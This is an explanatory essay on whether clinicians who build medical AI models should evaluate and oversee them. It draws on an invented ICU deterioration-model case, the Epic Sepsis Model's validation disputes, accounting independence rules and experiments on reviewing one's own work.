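# Domain experts who build AI models, and whether they should oversee them

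## Clinicians who build AI, and what overseeing it involves

A clinician-developer is a practising clinician who also builds or trains AI models, often for use in their own workplace. The model may score the risk of an unplanned admission, outline organs on a scan before radiotherapy, or suggest settings for a surgeon. Any hospital that uses such a model needs someone to oversee it, which involves testing it before use, checking its outputs in use, monitoring it afterwards, and being able to restrict or stop it. Few people understand both the medicine and the model, and those who do are often the ones who built it. Hospitals may therefore ask builders to evaluate their own work, and AI companies do something similar when they pay doctors both to train their models and to grade them.

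An invented case illustrates the difficulty. Dr Rao is an intensive-care doctor in a mid-sized hospital, where patients on the ordinary wards sometimes get worse for hours before anyone calls her team. To get an earlier warning, she spends her evenings training a deterioration model on five years of the hospital's records. Every hour, the model uses each patient's pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood tests to estimate their chance of dying or needing intensive care within the next day. When the estimate passes a threshold, an alert appears on the ward's computer and a nurse phones intensive care, where Rao takes the calls on some nights. After six months, the hospital's safety committee asks Rao to report on whether the model is safe enough to extend to more wards, because she knows it far better than anyone else in the hospital.

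Her model is clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians advice, alerts or risk scores for individual patients. A common example is a warning that a new prescription conflicts with a recorded allergy.

### The four tasks of oversight

Oversight sounds like one job, but the four tasks in it call on different abilities, and Rao could do one well and another badly.

Overseeing a model includes testing it before use. Builders of such models usually report the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. An AUC of 0.85 means that if Rao repeatedly drew one patient who deteriorated and one who did not, her model would score the first higher about 85 times in 100. But the figure depends on which patients she draws from. External validation means testing a model on patients or sites that played no part in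 building it, as when Rao sends hers to a hospital in another city and the staff there run it on their own past admissions. If that hospital plans to adopt the model, the same test also serves as its local evaluation, which is a test on data from the hospital that uses the model. A local evaluation at Rao's own hospital is an easier test, because the data reflect the same wards and record-keeping habits that shaped the model.

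Rao knows, as a visiting statistician would not, that doctors on her wards tend to order a lactate test when they are already worried. A model that relies on whether a lactate result exists is therefore partly detecting the doctors' suspicions, and will perform better on old records than at the bedside. But when Rao trained the model, she left out patients with less than twelve hours of data because the gaps broke her code, and she leaves them out again when she tests it, without thinking about it. Those patients are the new arrivals, about whom the staff know least. Heather Mattie, who works on algorithmic bias, made the general point to a panel described in Harvard Chan School's *The Hard Part Isn’t Vibe Coding* that the greatest risk is often a system that appears to work until someone splits its results by insurance status, geography or race.

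Checking individual outputs involves no statistics. At three in the morning, the man in bed nine has a low score, but he is grey and sweating. If Rao glanced at the score and walked on to bed ten, she would be showing automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. Because she built the model, she knows that it doesn't use skin colour or a nurse's unease, and this may keep her sceptical. She also remembers how well it did in testing, which may make her less so. Only trials can show which effect is stronger.

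Monitoring is slower and duller. The laboratory buys a new analyser, or the hospital opens an admissions unit that changes who ends up on the wards, and a model that worked in spring can be wrong by autumn without anyone noticing. Alerts also distort the data, because a patient who sets one off, gets prompt treatment and recovers is recorded as a false alarm. Somebody has to pull the figures every month and think about them. Rao could write the script in an afternoon, but she works shifts, has no paid hours for this, and has started on her next model. A hospital analyst with less insight but regular time set aside for monitoring might well do it better.

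Whether clinicians can stop a model depends more on their rank than on their knowledge. Suppose the alerts have become so frequent that nurses dismiss them unread. Rao knows which setting to change, but she is not senior enough to change it across the hospital, and the committee that could change it hears about the problem only from her. She also has a paper under review that describes the model as a success.

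### How clinicians come to hold both roles

Rao taught herself, but other clinicians go through formal training. A team at Guy's and St Thomas' hospital trust in London runs the main British scheme, the NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI. The fellowship's director told King's Health Partners (2026) that the aim is a "dual-domain workforce", skilled in both medicine and AI. Fellows keep their clinical jobs and spend two days a week for 12 months on a live project, with at least an hour of supervision a week (Deng, Ruta and colleagues, *Clinical AI Curriculum*, 2024). The scheme began with 11 fellows in 2022, and NHS Education for Scotland lists August 2026 as the start date for the fifth cohort (*NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI*).

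The sample projects in the curriculum differ in whether fellows review their own work. In one, the fellow tests a proprietary program, built by others, that looks for cancer in lymph-node slides. In another, on wrist fractures that are hard to see on X-rays, the fellow can help design the model and clean the data, then play a key part in validating the model and collecting feedback after deployment. The second project involves self-review, because the fellow judges work they helped to produce.

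On paper, the fellowship teaches clinicians to appraise published studies critically, understand local validation, set up monitoring after deployment, handle serious incidents, and recognise automation bias. It covers the authority to stop a model only indirectly, under incident handling. None of the learning objectives that Deng and colleagues list covers how to judge a model one has helped to build, or when to have someone else judge it.

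What fellows learned in practice depended on their placement. *Fellowship in Clinical AI* (Health Innovation Network, 2023) followed the first cohort through focus groups and interviews. Some projects were mostly technical development and others involved almost none, so the fellowship produces both clinicians who can develop models and clinicians who can deploy a model but have never trained one. Twelve months was too short for most fellows to take a model from design to evaluation, and some extended their placements to do so. One of them, whose project had only reached procurement and the drafting of a protocol, told the evaluators, "I would have been really disappointed if I had to hand this over". This is only one remark, and an understandable one, but this kind of attachment is why people worry about self-review.

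The fellows also said they had become better able to advocate for clinical AI, and people in every group the evaluators spoke to wanted the programme to produce people who would help spread AI through the health service. That is a reasonable ambition for a service short of such people, but promoting AI is a different job from finding fault with it. How good the fellows are at finding fault is unknown, because the evaluators asked what they felt they had learned and did not test them on a flawed model. Industry funding is a further complication. Digital Health's *Clinical AI fellowships to bring clinicians and industry together* reports that the vendor T-Pro is funding two extra places on the NHS scheme, and that a separate fellowship places clinicians inside companies, partly to change how they view industry.

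American doctors from any specialty can take a two-year fellowship in clinical informatics, the medical subspecialty that deals with health information systems. The official definition of the field, reproduced in the University of Illinois College of Medicine's *Clinical Informatics Fellowship*, includes "evaluating" systems as well as designing and implementing them. Columbia University's program combines project work with governance meetings, and fellows can gain experience in AI evaluation, AI governance and model monitoring (*Columbia/NYP Clinical Informatics Fellowship*). Clinical informatics is probably the route that comes closest to training an overseer, because fellows attend meetings where a hospital makes decisions about its systems.

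Data science fellowships tend to focus on building models. In its call for 2023 entrants, Stanford Medicine's *Clinical Data Science Fellowship* offered a full-time, one-year programme to people with a medical degree or a doctorate. Fellows build, model and test algorithms for patient care, meet with a clinical mentor and a data science mentor every day, and present their work at monthly seminars. They learn to test algorithms they built themselves, but the programme description doesn't mention training in independent evaluation.

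### Building without programming

Until recently, a clinician who could not program needed a colleague who could. Vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025, changed that. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, define it as software development in which a person describes the goal in ordinary language and checks the result by running the code rather than reading it. This matters for oversight because a person who works this way has seen only what the program did when they tried it. Michels and colleagues also found that the tools generate code reliably but are weak at detecting faults, so the person cannot safely leave the checking to the AI.

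Many of the resulting programs are harmless. In *Vibe coding for clinicians*, Ong, Livingstone and colleagues (2026) describe an eye clinic where doctors used a calendar to count the weeks since a patient's last injection. One of them built a working calculator in under fifteen minutes, and it saves about thirty seconds a patient. Hospital physicists built an inventory for radioactive seeds in a similar way, and Wang and Aramburu Núñez, in *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management*, report that team members with minimal coding experience could modify it. Other prominent examples need closer scrutiny. The cardiologist Michał Nedoszytko took seven days to build an app for patients to use after a consultation, and he came third in a hackathon with 13,000 applicants. But ICT&Health's *Doctors can now turn ideas into working AI tools in days* (2026) notes that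 he had worked in computing for more than 20 years. He himself firmly distinguishes making software from making it safe.

A calculator for eye surgery comes much closer to Rao's situation. *Codeless Development of a Customized SMILE Nomogram Using a Large Language Model* (Jun, Ryu and Yoo, 2025) describes a formula for the settings a surgeon enters into the laser when correcting short sight. The doctors had records of 1,268 eyes from one centre in Seoul. ChatGPT-4 fitted the formula on three-quarters of the eyes and wrote a web page to apply it, and the doctors did no coding or mathematics. On the remaining quarter, the formula did as well as ones from standard statistical software. Its mean error for the main lens power was 0.25 dioptres, compared with 0.42 for a simple rule of thumb.

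Those results are respectable, and the comparison with standard software does check the AI's arithmetic. But the test eyes came from the same centre and the same two years as the others, so this is internal validation, and Jun and colleagues leave external validation to future studies. *The VIBE-HI framework* (Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, 2026) nonetheless calls the calculator "clinically validated", which is a loose use of the term.

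Vibe coding teaches users only as much about evaluation as they think to ask. Ong and colleagues, who are enthusiasts and early adopters, warn that beginners may feel confident in a program while it accumulates problems they cannot see. Experience does not reliably prevent misplaced confidence. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi cite a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which 16 experienced developers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster and believed afterwards that they had been 20% faster, but were actually 19% slower. Coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date. The misjudgement is relevant to oversight because these were skilled people assessing work they had just done.

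Both groups respond by tying the amount of outside review to the risk. Ong and colleagues consider the developer's own testing enough for a personal tool that touches no patient data and no clinical decision. They would have a second person review the logic of a tool for a whole department, and would require formal validation and institutional review for anything that could directly influence clinical decisions. A program can come to need more review without being rewritten, simply because more people start to use it. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi are stricter. They borrow a rule from the programmer Simon Willison that nobody should ship code they could not explain to someone else. Where a tool informs treatment and clinicians may act on its output unverified, they would have engineers write and validate the code while the clinician only specifies what it should do. If Rao had built her model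 by vibe coding, neither scheme would have let her be its only judge. Both schemes are still proposals, and Alqheedan and Alzughaibi tried theirs on only four example tools. They also found no peer-reviewed report of an incident caused by a vibe-coded clinical tool, which they put down to how new the practice is.

### Better or worse than whom?

Whether clinician-developers make better or worse overseers depends on who else could do the job, and in a small hospital there may be no one. Rao probably understands far more about how her model could fail than a ward colleague who has never trained one. But compared with an outside team that includes a statistician, an engineer and an intensive-care doctor, her only advantage is local knowledge, and her stake in the result starts to look like a serious drawback.

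The answer may also change with the task, as it did for Rao between the test data, bedside use, the monthly figures and the decision to switch the model off. It also depends on whose model is under review. Some hospitals use models their own staff developed and others buy them, so the committee could just as well have asked Rao to report on a vendor's sepsis alert. She would have brought the same training to that report, but no paper of hers would have depended on it.

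Some argue that the people who build AI oversee it best, because building a model is how a person learns where models fail. Others hold that nobody, however skilled, should review their own model, since people overlook their own mistakes and have something to lose by finding them. A middle position is that builders should be the reviewers, but only of other people's models, where they can use what they know without having a stake in the result.

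## The view that those who build AI oversee it best

The argument for having builders oversee medical AI is that finding a model's serious faults tends to take both clinical and technical knowledge. A competent programmer can find most errors in code, but the worse faults are in the data, like the new arrivals Rao left out; in the labels, the recorded answers a model learns from; or in the workflow, as when doctors order a lactate test because they are already worried. A clinician with no technical training rarely sees such faults because they only show up across thousands of patients, and an engineer with no clinical training can look at the data and notice nothing odd. On this view, the few people who have both kinds of knowledge should do the overseeing. Most of them learned about models by building some, so in practice the overseers will be builders.

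The best-known failure in clinical prediction supports much of this argument, but it gives far less support to the idea that people should oversee models they built themselves.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but early sepsis is hard to recognise. More than half of American hospitals use electronic records from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

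One of them was the University of Michigan's, where the physician Karandeep Singh chaired the committee that oversaw machine learning. Healthcare Innovation reports that Singh grew curious about vendors who disclosed little about their models, and that nobody independent had validated this one. Singh and his colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63. The model triggered alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. A patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight such patients to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

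Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and Singh objected that departments and hospitals bill differently. Billing codes also don't show when sepsis began, so Epic used the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

Suppose a patient's organs begin to fail at noon, the score passes the alert threshold at three, and a doctor notices and orders antibiotics at four. The alert came an hour early by Epic's definition, but three hours late by a definition based on the patient's condition. If no doctor ever noticed the sepsis, the hospital probably never billed for it either, and the model would be counted as correct for not giving an alert.

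A second Michigan team later measured how much timing matters. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked at 77,582 stays, using the same definition of sepsis throughout. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they also dropped scores from after clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

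Part of that last drop came from having less data early in a stay, since the score of a simple comparison model based on vital signs and similar records also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. But the score of Epic's model fell further, and that model used antibiotics as an input. Kamran and colleagues concluded that it had been drawing on clinicians' suspicions, which is the same problem as Rao's lactate example, but in hundreds of hospitals.

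The choice of codes probably mattered as well. Another team measured the same Epic model against diagnosis codes and got 0.83, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. That team studied different patients at another hospital, so its result can't show how much of the difference came from the codes.

Epic disputed the Michigan findings. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, by Jercich, reports Epic's objection that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning needed before real use. The complaint about the threshold is weak because the AUC doesn't depend on one, so no other choice would have changed the 0.63. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more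 cases. Epic also called the threshold hypothetical, but it was within the range Epic recommended, and Michigan's operations committee had chosen it for live alerts.

Epic had a stronger argument when it pointed to 183 patients with sepsis whom the alerts identified and staff had not treated promptly. Finding them would have been beneficial, but there were alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, or about 38 stays for each of these patients.

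The alerts may still help patients despite poor accuracy on old records. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of Epic's alerts in its emergency department. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as the treating staff. Patients whose clinicians could see the alerts got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The evidence on deaths is weaker. The team that got 0.83 also reported 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis after its alerts began, but Dutta and colleagues warn that this team, too, identified its patients by billing code, and that closer attention to sepsis may have added milder cases to the count.

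Results also varied between hospitals. Researchers from Michigan and two other universities tested the model on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. It did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that it might be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. A hospital therefore needed a local evaluation because it could not rely on Epic's figure or Michigan's.

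### The revised model

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in August 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), that doctors from leading health organisations had helped it choose a new definition of sepsis. That definition, Sepsis-3, is the international consensus standard and combines suspected infection with organ dysfunction. Hospitals could now also fit the model to data from their own past patients.

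The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time outside researchers roughly confirmed the developer's figures. Wong and Singh, who had both worked on the 2021 study, also worked on this one.

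Serious problems remain. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next twelve hours. Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's advice to leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The gap is much the same as Rao's missing new arrivals, except that these researchers knew about it and reported it. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

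The model's measured accuracy also still depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores, then compared those scores with three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.85 under the definition used for public health surveillance, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which they had used to train the model, and 0.94 under the definition based on hospital quality reporting. A developer could therefore report a more flattering figure by choosing a different definition, without changing the model.

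Even Sepsis-3 may place the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read descriptions drawn from eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model could therefore predict that onset well and still give doctors little of the information they needed. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* describes a project, BIAlert, that addressed the labels directly by having a multidisciplinary expert unit confirm every case of sepsis as it happened.

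### Who found the fault

The sepsis case supports the claim that serious faults are hidden in labels and workflow, and most of the claim about knowledge. Someone could suspect the label only by knowing that doctors miss sepsis and that departments bill for it inconsistently. Proving the point then required matching the scores to the hour each patient fell ill and recalculating the results.

But one person need not have both skills. The 2021 team included doctors, nurses and engineers, and the 2024 team combined computer scientists with hospital physicians. Similarly, the 153 clinicians in the survey supplied medical judgement without needing to know how to train a model. People with both skills are useful in such teams, if only for translating between clinicians and engineers, and Singh seems to have been one of them. The scarcity of such people is a much bigger problem in a hospital like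 Rao's, which may have no engineers to put in a team.

The Michigan researchers had not built Epic's model, and Michigan was not one of the three organisations whose data went into it. Some of them had built other models. Kamran and Erkin Otles, a co-author of the 2021 study, had helped develop one that predicted which COVID-19 patients would deteriorate, and Kamran's team made its simple sepsis model only as a benchmark. Cisco Research, the National Science Foundation and a University of Michigan programme paid for the 2024 study, and none of them obviously competes with Epic in selling sepsis alerts.

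Academics who build models may still enjoy finding fault with a vendor's. Singh argued publicly that Epic deserved extra scrutiny because it both sells models and controls the platform other people's models run on, but he also told people to stop mocking the company. The Michigan work therefore came close to effective challenge, which is critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. It is good evidence that expertise helps in overseeing models, but no evidence that builders should review their own, because the model under review was a vendor's.

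Epic had plenty of expertise. Its staff tested the model against the kind of label they had trained it on, and such a test can miss a fault in the label even when it is done competently and honestly. Singh made a similar point when he said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. The gap fits the authorship effect, the tendency of studies by a tool's designers to report better results than studies by others, but it could have arisen without anyone distorting the figures.

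Defenders of builders can fairly reply that Epic knew from the beginning what its label was and that antibiotics were among the inputs, whereas the Michigan study came out three years after the model's release. Someone inside the company who looked for the fault could have found it in 2018. This inside knowledge is a real advantage, and Rao has it too. But a builder can write down how the labels were made and give the document to someone else, so the builder need not also be the one to judge the model. Singh's own remedy was more open models that outsiders could easily validate, and switch off if they proved useless.

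The newer studies also show that builders and outsiders are not always separate groups. All four of Wong's sites had adjusted the model to their own patients before testing it, and Dutta's team had trained the local version themselves. They still reported that it was poorly calibrated (its scores did not match patients' actual risk well) and raised too many false alarms. So people can be candid about a model they helped to train. Dutta's team had less at stake than Rao, though, since Epic had designed the model and their hospitals had not yet decided whether to use it.

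### Do hospitals that build models test more?

If building models makes people better at overseeing them, we might expect hospitals that build their own to check them more carefully. There is some evidence that they at least check more often. In a *Health Affairs* study of January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed survey answers from 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias, as McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*. Hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to do both. According to Healthcare Dive, 54% of the hospitals with predictive models used some they had built themselves.

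Testing has since become more common. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) compared the same survey with its successor in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. They found that the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% in a year. The share testing all or most of them for bias rose from 44% to 57%.

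Hospitals that build models may test more because they are richer. In Nong's data, hospitals with high operating margins and those in a larger hospital system also tested more. A hospital that can pay data scientists to develop a model can have the same people test the ones it buys. Nong described the pattern as a growing digital divide, and her team suggested cost and a lack of technical capacity among the reasons for skipping evaluation, as the Association of Health Care Journalists notes in *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Experience of building models may well help too, but a survey like this can't show that it causes the extra testing.

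A hospital that tests more of its models also doesn't necessarily test them more strictly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asks what proportion of a hospital's models staff have evaluated on local data. A hospital that calculated one AUC on a convenient sample of patients could give the same answer as one that had broken down its results by ward, age and ethnicity. Rao's test of her own model would count in full, even though the new arrivals were missing from it. The hospital's chief information officer usually answers the survey, and has some reason to present the hospital well.

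The figures also don't show whether the testers had built what they tested. In 2024, 66% of hospitals said that a committee or task force for predictive AI was accountable for evaluation, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff, and many named several of these. A clinician who builds models could belong to any of those groups. This matters most for models that hospitals build themselves, which Nong's team describes as outside the scope of federal regulation, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025). Some of these models may be tested only by the hospital itself.

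## The view that nobody should review their own model

If Rao tells the safety committee that she found no serious faults in her model, the model may have none, it may have faults she would rather not find, or it may have faults she can't see because she built it. The strongest argument that nobody should review their own model is that the committee can't tell which of these is true, however skilled Rao is, because her report would read the same in all three cases. People can hold this view without believing that builders are dishonest or incompetent.

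The argument combines two problems, incentives and a blind spot. Rao's incentives include money, career, reputation and loyalty to a project that took up her evenings. Her blind spot would remain even if she had nothing to gain. She doesn't notice that the new arrivals are missing from her test because she assumes a patient's record starts at twelve hours, which is the same assumption that caused the error. Either problem could produce an authorship effect, but they need different remedies. If the hospital paid Rao a bonus for every fault she found, she would search harder but still not look at the new arrivals.

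### How accountants define the conflict

Accountants have long faced both problems, because a firm that helps a company with its books may later audit them. The profession's international code of ethics, published by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), defines several threats to an accountant's judgement.

IESBA (2025) defines a self-interest threat as the threat that "a financial or other interest will inappropriately influence" an accountant's judgement or behaviour. Rao earns nothing from her model, but "other interest" would cover her paper under review and any promotion it might help her get. It would also cover the jobs of Boeing engineers who certified the company's aircraft on the regulator's behalf. It could arguably cover attachment to one's own work too. In experiments on what psychologists call the IKEA effect, people would pay more for a storage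 box they had assembled themselves than for an identical one that someone else had assembled. The experiments did not measure how well people spotted defects, so they are only weak evidence that Rao would overrate her model.

A self-review threat is the threat that an accountant "will not appropriately evaluate the results of a previous judgment" that their current work relies on. The definition doesn't depend on money or motive, so it includes the blind spot. When Rao tests her model, she relies on her own earlier decision about which patients to count. The definition also covers earlier judgements by anyone else in the same organisation. If the committee asked another doctor at Rao's hospital to write the report, the self-review threat would remain, because the hospital would be judging its own product.

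A familiarity threat arises when a long or close relationship with a client or employer makes an accountant "too sympathetic to their interests or too accepting of their work". Rao knows the ward nurses well, and may accept their records of breathing rates without asking how often busy nurses estimate them. Committee members may likewise have worked with Rao for years, and may approve a report from her that they would have questioned from a stranger.

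Under IESBA's rules, a firm may be able to manage a self-review threat for most clients, for example by having someone who took no part in the earlier work review it. For public interest entities, such as companies listed on a stock exchange, IESBA holds that no safeguard is enough, so it bans the audit firm from providing any service that might create a self-review threat to the audit. If hospitals followed the same logic, a colleague's check might be enough for the eye clinic's injection calculator, but not for a model that helps determine when a ward calls intensive care.

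IESBA is more flexible about familiarity, because it accepts that understanding a client is fundamental to a good audit. The partner who leads the audit of a public interest entity can serve for seven years before taking a five-year break. If a firm has too few people with the right knowledge to rotate partners, a regulator can exempt it and require an alternative, such as regular external review. A small hospital with only one Rao could reasonably ask for similar treatment. But the exemption applies only to the limit on years of service, and IESBA still doesn't allow a firm to audit its own work.

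These rules are accountants' decisions, not measurements of how badly people judge their own work. IESBA also requires auditors to appear independent to a reasonable and informed outsider, which could justify strict rules even if self-review did little harm. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how much harm self-review does.

### Experiments on people checking their own work

The most relevant experiment involved almost no incentives. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) paid 237 people online a flat fee of 70 cents to choose answers to five short logic problems and explain each choice. Participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation supposedly from another participant, and could change their own answers. On one problem, the answer and explanation attributed to the other person were the participant's own,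 and the answer labelled as the participant's was one they had not given.

About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed. Of the 108 in the analysis who had not noticed, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected it 66% of the time when it was wrong and 41% of the time when it was right, so they could partly tell good arguments from bad ones. The share with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

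A second experiment, with 174 people, tested whether participants had simply benefited from a second look at the problem. They gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer while writing. Few did, and participants were about as likely to abandon a right answer (13%) as a wrong one (17%). When they were then shown their own arguments as if a stranger had written them, those who didn't notice rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right answers.

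This is good evidence for a blind spot, but it has limits. People who had solved the problem were more likely to notice the switch, so those who remained were worse at it than average. They also believed they had given a different answer, and some may have rejected the "stranger's" argument just to defend it. Trouche and colleagues think people examine an argument closely when they dispute its conclusion and less closely when they agree, whoever wrote it. If so, a reviewer from another hospital who already believes in early-warning models may be nearly as lenient as Rao. When participants did look more closely, they also rejected more than 40% of their own correct arguments, so outside reviewers may reject some good models too.

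The evidence from proofreading is mixed. In one pair of experiments, people wrote an essay on student life and later looked for errors such as "student like" for "student life". After a 20-minute break, they found fewer errors in their own essays than in a stranger's. But they did better on a stranger's essay if they had already read a correct copy, so familiarity helped with other people's writing. After a second experiment with a two-week break, the researchers concluded that people probably struggle to proofread their own text because they are extremely familiar with it, not because they wrote it. A long break might therefore help Rao a little.

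Later studies found an advantage for authors. In one, a computer program planted wrong words in people's own passages and in other people's, and the results suggested that the errors were easier to notice in a familiar text. *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?* describes a simpler task, in which 36 people searched for a target letter and missed it less often in their own essay than in someone else's.

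Planted errors resemble only some of the faults in a clinical model. If the laboratory's new analyser began reporting a blood test in different units, Rao might well notice first, because she knows what her data should look like. But she chose to leave out the new arrivals herself, and that choice looks normal to her. The logic problems are a better guide to faults like this, because the participants believed their wrong answers when they gave them.

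Software engineers often advise programmers not to test their own code, but controlled evidence for this seems thin. *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, from 1978, had 59 experienced professionals test a small program using seven methods. They had not written the program, so the results can't show whether its author would have done worse. The methods that did best on errors found and cost had pairs test the program separately and then pool their findings. Individual testers' results also varied enormously. On this evidence, a hospital would do well to add a second tester but has no reason to exclude Rao's own tests.

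Testers can also misjudge how well they have tested. In a more recent experiment, participants applied two testing techniques and one code review technique, then said which they thought had been most effective, and 11 of the 23 were wrong. Rao's confidence that she has tested her model thoroughly is therefore weak evidence that she has.

Developers of medical AI have described both problems. For *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, Fantus, Li and colleagues held two focus groups in 2024 with 13 people from five American universities. Participants spoke of commercial pressure and of colleagues who cared about accuracy but rarely mentioned ethics. One had little ethics training and said, "sometimes I don't even know what the problems are". Another began to take ethics seriously only after outside reviewers at a journal raised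 it. The sample is too small to show how common either experience is, and more than half of the participants were graduate students or research assistants.

### What the doctor owes the patient

Unlike an auditor, who works for investors and others who rely on the accounts, Rao is responsible for her patients' health. They are entitled to a judgement that considers only their interests. Her model makes it harder for her to give them one, because its predictions include who needs intensive care, and on some nights she makes that decision.

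Suppose the model gives a high score to a woman whose condition is borderline. If Rao admits her, the prediction will be recorded as correct, but if Rao leaves her on the ward and she recovers, it will be recorded as a false alarm. Rao's clinical decision therefore affects how accurate her model appears. She may admit the woman because she trusts the score, without thinking about her paper at all, but the bed could still go to someone who needs it less than another patient. A doctor who had not built the model could also trust it too much, but would have no paper that benefited from the admission.

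The woman probably doesn't know any of this. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, by Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, describes focus groups held in 2025 with 19 people at the Texas Medical Center, a large group of hospitals and universities in Houston. Clinicians and patient advocates disagreed about telling patients when AI was in use, although only two of the 19 were patient advocates. A new Texas law requires health workers to disclose any use of AI in diagnosis, but a patient could learn that AI was involved without learning that the doctor had built it. The study itself recorded each participant under one main role, although some had several.

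Surgeons who use devices they invented face a similar conflict. A surgeon who designed a knee implant may know better than anyone when it suits a patient and how to fit it. She may also earn a royalty on every implant sold, a more direct financial interest than Rao has. A hospital could remove much of that interest by not letting her earn anything from implants she fits herself, but there is no equally simple way to stop Rao from gaining a reputation from her model.

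The surgeon's patients also have more protection. She normally meets them before the operation, when she can explain that she designed the implant and they can ask for a different one or a second opinion. Patients on the ward don't choose Rao's model, which scores all of them every hour. If an implant loosens, the patient feels pain and seeks help, perhaps from another surgeon who has no reason to defend the design. When Rao's model misses someone, the patient gets worse, as patients on those wards did before the model existed. Unless someone deliberately searches for missed cases, the family and Rao may never learn that there should have been an alert.

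### Disclosure, blinding and preregistration

The usual remedies for conflicts of interest deal with incentives better than with the blind spot.

Disclosure would mean telling the committee, and perhaps patients, that Rao built the model and has a paper that depends on it. The committee would know to be cautious, but not how much to discount her conclusions, and her own judgement would be no better. She might even argue for the model more freely once she had declared her interest. People notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, so she could sincerely add that the interest had not affected her. A patient too ill to go elsewhere could do little with the information. Disclosure also can't reveal an assumption that Rao doesn't know she has made.

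Blinding means hiding information that could sway a judgement. Rao could ask two doctors who can't see the model's scores to decide from the notes which patients had needed intensive care. This would stop her from giving the model the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases, whether or not she meant to. But the doctors would still assess only the patients she hadn't excluded, which would leave out the new arrivals.

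The logic experiments suggest that blinding could also be used to hide from Rao that the model is her own. This could help with the blind spot as well as with incentives. But when the researchers disguised a short argument that participants had written minutes earlier, about half said they had noticed, and Rao would surely recognise a model she had spent months building.

Preregistration requires Rao to write down the patients, the outcome, the alert threshold and the pass mark before she runs the test, and to file the plan with someone else. This is probably the most effective of the three against incentives, because it prevents her from choosing a flattering measure afterwards. The choice of measure can matter a great deal, as the definition of sepsis did for Epic's revised model. Preregistration is weaker when the test uses old records, as Rao's does, because she may already know roughly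 what they show.

If Rao writes the plan alone, it will also contain her blind spot. She would specify "patients with at least twelve hours of data" because that is how she thinks of her dataset, and then follow the plan. But the phrase would be in writing, and a nurse from the admissions unit who read it before the test might ask what happens to patients with less data.

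## The view that builders should review other people's models

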